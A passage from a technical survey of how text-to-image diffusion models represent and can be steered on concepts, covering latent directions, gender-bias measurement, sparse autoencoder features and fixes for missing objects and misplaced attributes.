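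| Profession | Δ, SD 1.5 | Women in pictures, SD 1.5 | Δ, SDXL | Women in pictures, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% | 0.0172 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25% | 0.0398 | 10% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23% | 0.0472 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10% | 0.0616 | 7% |
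| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 2% | 0.0736 | 0% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

The two measures broadly agree. Across the ten professions, the correlation between Δ and the share of women is about −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. But Δ is unreliable for comparing individual professions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, chefs have a lower Δ than doctors, although only 12% of the chefs are women, compared with 45% of the doctors.

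Zeng and colleagues conclude that SDXL is more biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures support this, since SDXL generated a smaller share of women in eight of the ten professions. Judging from the percentages, though, there were probably only about 60 pictures per profession for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 for SDXL. SDXL's larger values of Δ are weaker evidence, because the two models have different h-spaces and distances in them may not be on the same scale.

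The results also depend on which words represent gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave a similar pattern across professions (correlation 0.92), but "Ms." and "Mr." gave a weaker match (0.72). In SDXL, the correlation was at least 0.96 for "woman" and "man" but only 0.50 for the titles. Names and titles also suggest age or culture, which may explain the difference. Four of the 100 prompts meant to be neutral contain "his" or "her", a small flaw that could affect the results for teachers, lawyers and scientists.

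The choice of scenes may matter even more. Before editing the defaults of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Orgad and colleagues found 2% women among farmers and 85% among teachers. SCALEX found 23% and 58% in version 1.5. The two models are closely related, so much of the gap probably comes from the prompts and the way each team classified the pictures. Any figure for a model's bias therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it.

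SCALEX can also rank descriptions that don't mention gender. Among captions about "a person", a bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to "a man", and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to "a woman". Zeng and colleagues also grouped the vectors of 24,700 food captions automatically, to look for associations that nobody had thought to test. Soups, sandwiches and salads formed groups, as expected, but food on square plates and food on rectangular plates also each formed their own group. Adding the average vector of the square-plate group to a new picture produced a square plate, so the group corresponded to something the model could draw.

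That last step is important for claims about bias because a distance between vectors shows an association inside the model, but only pictures can show whether it affects what users see. Zeng and colleagues also added the difference between "a woman" and "a man" to pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist, and each figure became a woman. They give only a few examples of these edits and don't report how much else changed.

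### What replaces h-space in a diffusion transformer

A diffusion transformer keeps the same number of tokens from its first block to its last, so it has no layer like h-space. FluxSpace uses the attention outputs of FLUX.1 [dev] instead. To add glasses, it calculates each attention layer's output for three prompts: the original, "eyeglasses", and an empty one. It then removes the part of the "eyeglasses" output that points the same way as the empty prompt's output, and adds the rest to the original output.

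Suppose the output for "eyeglasses" is (4, 3) and the output for the empty prompt is (2, 0). The part of the eyeglasses output that lies along the empty-prompt output is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 3) as the direction for glasses. A strength setting scales this vector, and an optional mask restricts it to positions that attend strongly to the edit word. For changes of overall style, FluxSpace also edits the pooled CLIP vector.

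Dalva and colleagues tested FluxSpace on glasses and smile edits, using 60 images. In the glasses test, the similarity between the original and edited images, measured with features from the DINO vision model, was 0.94 for FluxSpace and 0.79 for Concept Sliders on FLUX. Fifty people rated how well the edits matched the request and preserved the face, giving FluxSpace 4.19 out of 5 and the sliders 3.34. Two other methods matched the word "eyeglasses" better according to CLIP but changed the faces more. The team adjusted the strength and starting step for each edit, so these results don't show that one setting works across tasks.

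Unlike h-space, FluxSpace recalculates the direction for every image and every step, so there is no single vector for "glasses" that a researcher could save and test elsewhere.

*SHIFT* describes a method closer to the simple recipe, averaging the differences in FLUX's text tokens across 20 pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". It takes the vectors at the end of each block instead of inside the attention layer, because a block adds its result to its input, so the output also includes any difference already present in the input. Suppose a text activation enters a block as 2 without the concept and 5 with it, and the block adds 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The output is then 3 without the concept and 7 with it. If the prompt lacks the concept, correcting only what the block adds gives 2 + 2 = 4, while correcting the block's output gives 7.

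A vector from the first denoising step worked about as well at every step as a separate vector for each, which resembles the consistency of h-space. Vectors from FLUX.1 [schnell] had the added advantage of working in a related model, FLUX.1 [dev]. In a test with 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, subtracting a nudity direction reduced the nude body parts found by a detector from 612 to 105. Picture quality and prompt fidelity on ordinary captions hardly changed, though stronger settings reduced both. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach in Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding the difference between an unwanted concept and a safe one to the text side of selected blocks.

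The best evidence that fixed vectors can control a transformer comes from a study of general skills rather than individual words, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) started with models that other teams had improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better pictures. They froze the original model and added fixed vectors to the output of its blocks. The vectors differed by block and by stage of the run but were the same for every prompt, seed and token.

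They obtained the vectors either by averaging the difference between the improved and original models' activations, or by adjusting the vectors until the original model's predictions matched those of the improved one. The table shows how much of the improvement each method recovered in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Skill that the training rewarded | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
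| Matching human preferences | 61% | 91% |
| Writing the requested text | 22% | 94% |
| Objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | 12% | 96% |

For written text, the useful part of the fitted vectors pointed almost entirely away from the average. Averaging can therefore miss a direction that exists, so its failure is poor evidence that a model has no direction for a concept.

Meral and colleagues also tested how the vectors affect the image by making the image tokens attend to the text keys and values of the unmodified model. This removed most of the improvement in written text and human preference, so the vectors work mainly by changing what image tokens take from the text. These findings and the results from SHIFT make the text tokens at the end of each block the most promising replacement for h-space, although a researcher has to choose among dozens of blocks instead of using one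 narrow layer.

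## Finding neurons and sparse features for a concept

Many methods for finding a latent direction start from a chosen concept, such as "old". Researchers have also looked for parts of the model that each stand for one concept. If such parts exist, researchers could list what a model represents without first guessing the concepts. An early attempt searched the model's individual weights. Most later work trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features.

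### Concept neurons in Cones

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "concept neurons" tied to a particular subject, such as someone's own cat. These "neurons" are parameters, individual entries in the matrices that compute keys and values in the attention layers. The name is misleading because a neuron is normally a unit whose activation depends on the input, while these parameters stay the same for every prompt.

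The search starts with a few photographs of the cat and a made-up word for it, V*. A loss, L, measures how badly the model reconstructs the photographs from "a V* cat", plus how badly it reconstructs ordinary cats. For each parameter θ, the method checks whether moving it towards zero would lower the loss. It would if

θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

Suppose a parameter is 0.5 and the slope of the loss there is 0.2. Their product is 0.1, and shrinking the parameter to 0.4 lowers the loss by about 0.02. If the parameter is −0.5 with the same slope, the product is −0.1, and moving it toward zero, to −0.4, raises the loss. The slope changes as the parameter shrinks, so Cones repeats the calculation at several values, adds up the products and selects the parameters whose total exceeds a threshold.

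It then sets the selected parameters to zero, after which prompts containing V* produce the cat. For one subject, it zeroes about 1.3% of the parameters in these layers. Zeroing the parameters for a cat and a wooden pot together produced both, and with some further tuning the method could put four subjects in one picture. In the one layer the team compared, the sets for the cat and the pot shared 2.4% of their parameters. Two random sets, each containing 1.3% of the layer, would share about 0.7%, so the cat and pot sets are largely separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

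These results don't show that the parameters stored the cat. The cat appears when they are set to zero, so if anything they were suppressing it. Cones also uses the photographs to choose which parameters to zero, which is a form of training, and the list of parameter positions takes up 1.4 megabytes. Cones is a compact way to teach a model a new subject, but it offers little evidence about what the word "cat" does in an ordinary prompt.

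### Why one unit can mix several concepts

Ordinary neurons do respond to the input, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many units.

The directions can be nearly, but not all exactly, at right angles to each other. A space of d dimensions has room for at least exp(dε²/8) directions whose pairwise dot products are at most ε. For d = 1,280, the size of the activations that Surkov and colleagues studied, and ε = 0.3, this lower bound is about 1.8 million directions.

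In this invented example, a layer with two units represents three features. The activation at one image position is (−1.2, 1.6), which is twice the direction for "metal".

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (−1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| fur | (1, 0) | −1.2 |
| metal | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| red | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.56 |

The first unit is at −1.2, but it would also be at −1.2 if the position were red instead of metal, so we can't distinguish the two from that unit alone. We can distinguish them by comparing the whole activation with each direction. This method is less accurate when several features are present. If fur and metal both have strength 1, the activation is (0.4, 0.8), and both dot products are only 0.4. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

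### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions beforehand, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b) + a))

h′ = W_dec s + b

Here h is the activation at one image position, s is a long list of feature strengths, and h′ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and a and b are learned offsets. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the squared error ‖h − h′‖². In the example above, with k = 1, the encoder would keep "metal" at strength 2, and the decoder would rebuild (−1.2, 1.6) exactly.

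TopK is one of several methods for keeping feature activations sparse. Others penalise the total strength of the active features (L1) or learn a separate threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

Surkov and colleagues applied the method to SDXL Turbo in five steps:

1. **Collect activations.** They ran the model on 1.5 million captions. For each of four transformer blocks, they saved what the block added to the network's activations at every position of a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million vectors per block.
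2. **Train.** Each block got its own autoencoder. The best ones had 5,120 features, with at most 160 active at any position.
3. **Find examples.** For each feature, they picked out the pictures in which it was most active and drew its strengths as a heat map.
4. **Name the feature.** For one block, GPT-4o compared these pictures with unrelated ones and wrote a short label, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses".
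5. **Add it during generation.** At chosen positions, they added the feature's direction f to the block's contribution Δ, so that Δ′ = Δ + A·f, where A sets the strength.

The last step adds f to the original activation instead of decoding an edited list of strengths, so the edit doesn't introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In Stable Diffusion XL, adding a tiger-texture feature to both the pass with the prompt and the pass without it had no visible effect, because guidance amplifies only the difference between the two. Adding the feature to the pass with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best.

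### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo do

The features suggest that the four blocks have different jobs.

| Block | Apparent role | What its features do |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1, before the narrowest layer | composition | add or remove whole elements of a scene |
| mid.0, at the narrowest layer | unclear | have only subtle effects |
| up.0.0, just after it | local details | change things like buttons, collars and jaws |
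| up.0.1, next in line | colour, texture and style | change light, shadow and surfaces |

For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, several active features in the composition block corresponded to phrases such as "wearing a tuxedo". The style block's features, which included lighting, shadows and animal hair, were harder to match with words.

Pictures that strongly activate the same feature also resemble one another. In the composition block, their average CLIP similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for pictures that strongly activate the same neuron, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. But features are often inactive in pictures of what their labels describe. On average, a feature was active in 60% of the pictures generated from the 100 captions closest to its label, compared with 6% for a random baseline.

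To test how features affect images, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, which has 296 pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". The model's runs on the two prompts start from the same noise, and a segmentation program outlines the animal in each image. Each feature's score is its share of the total activation inside the pig minus its share inside the bunny. A feature that makes up 10% of the total in the pig and 2% in the bunny scores 0.08. The method adds the highest-scoring features to the bunny's run and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones.

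In eight of nine kinds of edit, edits made with sparse features matched the new prompt better than those made with neurons, for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting objects, which often moved elsewhere in the image instead of disappearing. The features that mattered for changing objects came mostly from up.0.0, and those for colour, material, background and style came mostly from up.0.1. Few came from the composition block, perhaps because the two images in a pair already have similar compositions.

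The autoencoders were trained only on images generated in one step, but their features also worked in four-step runs of SDXL Turbo and in ordinary Stable Diffusion XL, which takes 20 steps or more.

### Dead features in FLUX

FLUX needs an extra step before autoencoder training. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], and at first more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they hardly ever became active. This happened because a few dozen directions contain most of the variation in FLUX's activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations reasonably well from those directions alone. For example, if one of 1,000 numbers has a variance of 9,000 and the others have a variance of 1 each, reproducing only that number explains 90% of the total variance.

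The team rescaled the activations so that they varied equally along every principal direction, which reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash write an explanation of each feature and judge whether new pictures fitted it. Sparse features generally scored higher than the model's own neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

Adding an anime feature to a run changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person", and subtracting features removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a middle layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to it. Surkov and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on the same layer, got good results by adding a feature's direction to the output of that layer and every later one, so a feature's effect may depend on how many layers it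 is added to.

### Features over the denoising steps

Single-step training can't show how features develop during a run, so Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They named the features using vision programs instead of a language model. The programs outlined and labelled the objects in pictures generated from 40,000 captions, and a feature received an object's label if its active area overlapped the object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

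These labels make it possible to predict the layout before the picture exists. At each position, the method compares the labels of the most active features with a word from the prompt. At the first step, the predicted regions overlapped the finished objects with an average IoU of about 0.26. This is a modest score, since guessing the whole image scored about 0.20 in the test of DAAM, though on different pictures. The predictions improved until the middle of the run and then levelled off.

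The stronger evidence comes from interventions. In some, the team tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. In others, they tried to change the overall look, for instance to a cartoon.

| Part of the run | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | the object goes to the chosen quarter | the layout changes but the style doesn't |
| Next 40% | fails, with some distortion | works, and the layout stays the same |
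| Last 20% | changes only small details | changes only fine texture |

In one middle-stage attempt, a teacup in the target quarter turned into a book, while the large book already in the picture did not move. It is a little less certain that early attempts to change style fail, because the team found the cartoon feature in the middle-step autoencoder and then chose the early feature with the most similar labels, which may not have been a true counterpart.

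### Searching for a feature by text

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and someone who wants a red dress in an image has to find the right feature. RIEBench finds it by comparing two runs, which requires the target picture to exist already. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches using only text.

For each feature, the method collects the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model that maps pictures and text into a shared space, turns each patch into a vector. The method averages these vectors, weighting each by how strongly its patch activates the feature, and uses the result to represent the feature in the search index. A text query retrieves the feature with the most similar vector.

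Searching for "red dress" directly tends to find features for dresses, so D-Scope can also subtract a plainer query such as "dress", which Xu and colleagues call contrastive retrieval. In an invented example, the first number in each vector stands for dresses and the second for redness. "Red dress" is (0.8, 0.6), "dress" is (1, 0), the dress feature is (1, 0), and the red feature is (0, 1). In the direct search, the dress feature scores 0.8 and the red feature 0.6, so the dress feature ranks first. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves (−0.2, 0.6), and the red feature then ranks first.

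D-Scope applies the feature by adding its direction at the positions covered by the dress at every denoising step, while keeping the prompt and noise fixed. The test used 1,000 cases, with ten prompts for each of 100 target concepts. The concepts covered colours, materials, patterns, local appearance and local shape or state. Some prompts did not specify the attribute, and others named a conflicting one.

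The table shows the increase in SigLIP similarity between the target region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. The dense reference is a direction computed from the difference between a run with the original prompt and a run with the target prompt, much like the simple recipe for latent directions. SANA is the multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint is derived.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
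|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, direct search, average | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| One feature, contrastive search, average | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| One feature, contrastive search, best autoencoder | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Dense reference direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

With the best autoencoder, a single feature achieves 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from the dense direction in the three models, without needing a target run. Rewriting the prompt scores higher than the single feature in all three but changes the rest of the picture much more. In SANA-Sprint, the LPIPS change outside the target region was 0.393 for the rewritten prompt, 0.166 for the best single feature and 0.147 for the dense direction.

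Two choices probably make the gains look larger than they would be in normal use. For each case, the team tried several strengths and kept the highest-scoring one, for both the dense direction and the features. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to score the result, which favors features that fit SigLIP 2's representation of "red". Human ratings, or a random feature with the same choice of strengths, would give a firmer baseline.

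Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders with 18,432 features each, one for every combination of two image models, five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the data. Reconstruction quality poorly predicted how many features were usable. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, or about 280. Only 0.5% of the features sampled from it were active in enough pictures to be included in the search index.

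Starting training with the offset b set to the average activation increased the share of features in use in every comparison. With the L1 and JumpReLU rules, this made the index 1.8 to 4.4 times as large and improved the edits in 22 of 24 comparisons. With TopK, the index already held more than 12,000 features, and enlarging it further didn't reliably improve the edits.

### Removing and inserting the same concept

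If a set of features represents "bird", removing those features should remove birds, and adding the features should produce birds. Most studies test only one of these. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested both for 20 kinds of object in SDXL Turbo, using Surkov and colleagues' autoencoder for the composition block.

ESSI first generates pictures of each object and outlines the objects with a segmentation program. To find features for birds, for example, it ranks the features by their share of the activation inside birds minus their share inside other objects, the same kind of score as in RIEBench. It then looks for the smallest set of features, with a limit of 64, from which a simple classifier can tell bird positions from background. The target is at least 95% of the accuracy the classifier gets from all 5,120 features.

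ESSI sets the strength of the change using a second classifier, which reads the original activations. For removal, it picks the weakest change after which this classifier still recognises no more than 5% of the bird positions it recognised before. For insertion, it picks the weakest change after which the classifier labels at least 95% of the positions in another object as bird. The search uses stored activations, so ESSI doesn't have to generate new pictures for every setting.

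The main competitor, SAeUron, does generate pictures, trying many combinations of the number of features and their strength. Baker scored removal on 1,000 prompts, one for each object in each of 50 styles. The table gives the share of target objects that a classifier no longer recognised and the share of other objects that it still recognised. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's output for the inserted object, divided by the average change for the other 19. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations per concept, in quadrillions.

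| Method and strength setting | Target removed | Others kept | Insertion score | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 1.99 | 0.03 |
| ESSI, trial and error | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 | 31 |
| SAeUron, automatic | 72.2% | 97.8% | 2.59 | 250 |
| SAeUron, trial and error | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 | 250 |

ESSI's feature search needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's, but its best results also require choosing the strength by trial and error, which reduces the saving to about eightfold. SAeUron is better at removal. ESSI has the highest insertion score, though the lead is small and comes from a single seed. The score also uses absolute changes, so a fall in the classifier's output for "bird" would count as much as an equal rise.

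A good result on one of the two tests does not guarantee a good result on the other, even with features chosen for the same object. For SAeUron, trial and error improved removal by more than 20 points but slightly lowered the insertion score.

### Concepts that models produce too rarely or too often

Sparse features can also help find concepts that nobody thought to test. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large web collection used to train many image models, and generated new pictures from the same captions. They then compared how strongly 32,000 features appeared in the two sets:

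δ = σ(average strength in generated pictures − average strength in real pictures)

The function σ converts the difference to a number δ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. The team calls a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2.

The comparison covered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Some gaps appeared in only one model, such as a pan that Kandinsky left out. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82 across all concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Rare concepts tended to have larger gaps than common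 ones.

The features in this study come from DINOv2, a vision model that processes finished pictures. They can show that Stable Diffusion draws too few bird feeders, but not whether the text encoder, the image network or the training data causes this. Web captions are also unreliable. If a caption doesn't mention the bird feeder in its photograph, a model given that caption as a prompt can leave the feeder out and still follow the prompt. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions explain some of the largest differences, so each suspected gap needs checking with prompts that name the concept.

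### Objections to sparse features

The methods for naming and retrieving features mostly rely on the images that activate them, but a feature that responds to a concept may not produce it. Xu and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that steering language models worked better when features were chosen by their effect on the output rather than by what activates them. In the middle block of SDXL Turbo, for example, features respond to recognisable things, such as necks or people in the background, yet changing them barely alters the image. A label is therefore only a guess about what a feature does until someone has tested it by adding and removing the feature.

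The features also depend on the training run. Xu and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. Bohacek and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real data points. Most of the other studies used ordinary autoencoders, and the 150 in D-Scope were each trained with one seed. If a concept is missing from one autoencoder's features, the image model may still represent it.

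The learned features also may not match the concepts people care about. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, avoid this problem by choosing the concepts first. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, such as hair colour, pose and setting, and gave each attribute its own block of ten numbers. They then trained a decoder to rebuild Stable Diffusion 3.5's text embeddings from the blocks for the attributes in each prompt. Swapping the brown-hair block for the blond-hair block changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including pictures with combinations of attributes absent from the training prompts. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. The method can't discover concepts that aren't on the list, so it lacks the main attraction of an ordinary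 autoencoder.

The most serious objection to sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods often work as well. Xu and colleagues cite AxBench, a test of language models in which prompting and other simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders. The results for image models are more mixed. In RIEBench, copying a block's whole contribution from one object to the other was highly effective, and moving more sparse features only brought the result closer to that of the full copy. Sparse features did better when the aim was to change one thing and leave the rest alone. In D-Scope, the dense direction beat every autoencoder, but it needed a picture of the target beforehand. Baker questions whether image models need sparse autoencoders at all, since the models' ordinary units may mix concepts less than researchers assume.

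## Diagnosing a prompt the model fails to follow

A text-to-image model can fail by leaving out an object, merging two objects into one, giving an attribute to the wrong object, or drawing both senses of an ambiguous word. Each failure can have several causes. If "a red cube and a blue ball" produces two red objects, the encoder may have mixed "red" into the vector for "ball", or the image network may have applied "red" at the ball's positions. A researcher can distinguish these causes by correcting one of them, keeping the prompt and seed the same, and checking whether the image improves.

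### Missing and merged objects

Tang and colleagues suspected that Stable Diffusion 2.0 has trouble drawing two similar objects together. They wrote 1,000 prompts that each named two objects, half with similar nouns, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and half with dissimilar ones, such as "a cake and a bus". Three people looked at each image and picked out the objects they saw from a list of 28. An image counted as correct if it showed both objects in the prompt.

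| | Similar nouns | Dissimilar nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Images with both objects | 52% | 61% |
| Overlap of the two DAAM maps (mIoU) | 46.7 | 22.9 |

Similarity explains only part of the problem, since 39% of the dissimilar pairs failed too. The overlap between the two maps predicted failure better. When the overlap was 40 or less, 72% to 78% of the images were correct, depending on the kind of pair, compared with only 10% to 36% when it was 60 or more.

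But the overlap could be a result of the failure. If the model draws only a giraffe, the thresholded map for "zebra" still has to cover something, and the giraffe is the most zebra-like thing in the picture. Maps from the early steps, before either animal has formed, would be more informative. A stronger test is to raise the attention to "zebra" and see whether a zebra appears.

Attend-and-Excite, the method of Chefer and colleagues, does roughly that. In each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, it goes through the following procedure:

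1. Run the U-Net and average its 16 by 16 attention maps, leaving out the start token.
2. Smooth the map of each object word, so that one isolated position can't produce a high value on its own.
3. Find the highest value in each map and compute the loss from the word whose highest value is lowest: L = max_s (1 − max A_s), where A_s is the map of object word s.
4. Change the latent slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, z′ = z − α∇L, where α is the step size, and continue denoising from z′.

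Suppose the highest value is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog". Their losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so L is 0.8 and the update works only on "frog". At three points in the run, the method repeats the update until every object word reaches a minimum value, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8. Chefer and colleagues raise the minimum gradually because too many updates at once can make the picture incoherent.

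In the Attend-and-Excite user study, 65 people chose the best of four methods for each prompt. Attend-and-Excite got 91% of the votes for prompts with two animals, against 2% for plain Stable Diffusion, and about 77% for prompts with coloured objects. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) had people count how often an object was missing, which votes don't measure. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Attend-and-Excite and their own method, SynGen, which targets misplaced attributes.

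| Prompts | Error | Stable Diffusion | Attend-and-Excite | SynGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, with colours | object missing | 20.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| | attribute on a wrong object | 68.6% | 63.8% | 23.8% |
| Unusual attributes, such as "a pink spotted panda" | object missing | 26.2% | 10.8% | 16.3% |
| | attribute on a wrong object | 30.4% | 31.6% | 19.5% |
| Natural captions with several colours | object missing | 36.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
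| | attribute on a wrong object | 27.2% | 26.4% | 14.4% |

Raising attention to the neglected word brings back nearly all the missing objects on short prompts but hardly helps on natural captions. Either something else causes most of the omissions with natural captions, or one position of strong attention per word isn't enough in a crowded scene.

Even when the repair works, it doesn't prove that low attention caused the omission. Attend-and-Excite changes the latent, and the new latent may already contain something frog-like that then attracts attention to "frog". A successful repair does show that the encoder's output was good enough to produce a frog, because the text embedding stays the same.

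### Attributes on the wrong object

Tang and colleagues also measured how much the maps of grammatically related words overlap. In each pair, one word depends on the other, called the head, as "red" depends on "cube" in "red cube". If the "red" map covers ten positions, the "cube" map covers eight, and they share six, then 60% of the "red" map lies inside the "cube" map and 75% of the "cube" map lies inside the "red" map. The table gives these percentages for the ten most common relations in 1,000 COCO captions, about 8,000 pairs.

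| Relation | Example (dependent → head) | Dependent's map inside head's | Head's map inside dependent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound noun | ice → cream | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Punctuation | comma → word | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| Nouns joined by "and" | dog → cat | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| Article | the → cube | 54.8% | 52.2% |
| Preposition | on → table | 51.7% | 58.1% |
| Clause describing a noun | lying → dog | 67.4% | 79.3% |
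| Subject of a verb | dog → runs | 76.4% | 63.9% |
| Adjective | red → cube | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| Noun after "of" | oranges → pile | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Object of a verb | ball → throws | 75.6% | 46.3% |
| Unrelated words, for comparison | | 65.1% | 66.1% |

A verb's map covers its subject and object, which makes sense because an action involves both. More surprisingly, an adjective's map is usually larger than its noun's, even though one would expect the redness of a red cube to stay inside the cube. Adjectives are no more confined to their nouns than unrelated words are to each other, but the unrelated pairs include words like "the", whose maps are broad anyway.

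To test whether this affects the image, Tang and colleagues fixed all the attention maps to those of "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then changed the adjective. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street. They note that this isn't always a fault, since a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty shed.

The experiment has two possible explanations. "Wooden" may affect the shed directly because the adjective's map is broad, or it may do so through Stable Diffusion's end-of-text vectors, which also encode the adjective and can affect the whole picture. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* supports the second explanation, since it traces misplaced attributes in image editing to the end-of-text vectors, which mix attributes from across the prompt. One could test the two explanations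 by keeping "wooden" in the word vectors but taking the end-of-text vectors from a prompt without it. If the shed still turns wooden, the word's own vector is enough to cause the leak.

**Aligning the maps.** SynGen acts on the attention maps. It uses a grammar program to find which adjective belongs to which noun, then updates the latent during the first 25 steps so that their maps match. The measure of mismatch between two maps A and B, each rescaled to add up to one, is

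D(A, B) = ½ Σ A ln(A/B) + ½ Σ B ln(B/A)

Suppose there are only two positions, "cube" has the map (0.9, 0.1), and "red" is spread evenly, (0.5, 0.5). The mismatch is 0.44. If "red" moves to (0.8, 0.2), it falls to 0.04. The loss adds up D for matching pairs and subtracts the average D between those words and the rest of the prompt, so it also pushes "red" and "cube" away from "ball". Both parts are needed. When raters compared four versions on 100 prompts, the full loss won 27 times, pushing apart alone won three times and pulling together alone never won. (Most prompts had no majority winner.)

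On the short prompts in the earlier table, SynGen reduced misplaced attributes from 68.6% to 23.8%. Attend-and-Excite only reduced them to 63.8%, but it raised the share of attributes that appeared on the correct object from 59% to 82%. Both can happen because the same red can appear on the cube and the ball. Restoring a missing object allows its attribute to appear on it, but doesn't stop that attribute from appearing on other objects too.

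**Restricting the adjective.** *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test than SynGen, which also changes the latent. Its method, focused cross-attention, runs the model once to find where each noun acts, then runs it again and blocks the adjective wherever its noun's map is weak. The first run can stop after 10% of the steps with almost no loss of accuracy.

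In DeepFloyd IF, this increased the share of pictures with two correctly coloured objects from 35.6% to 43.1%. The paper's table of human ratings shows colour leaks falling from 73.0% to 60.6%, but its text gives a drop of only 2.5 points. Either way, most of the leaks remained. The colour may have travelled through the T5 vectors or between image positions, or the noun maps may have been inaccurate. Broad adjective maps are therefore at most part of the problem.

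Trusca and colleagues also found that plain models could draw "yellow grass and silver fence" but failed when the colours were swapped, so a correct picture may reflect the model's defaults rather than the prompt. They then tested whether CLIP could match real photographs to the correct one of two captions with swapped attributes. CLIP was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 91% for a model they trained for the task. CLIP scores are therefore a poor way to check whether a repair has put the colours in the right place.

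### Features that leak between objects

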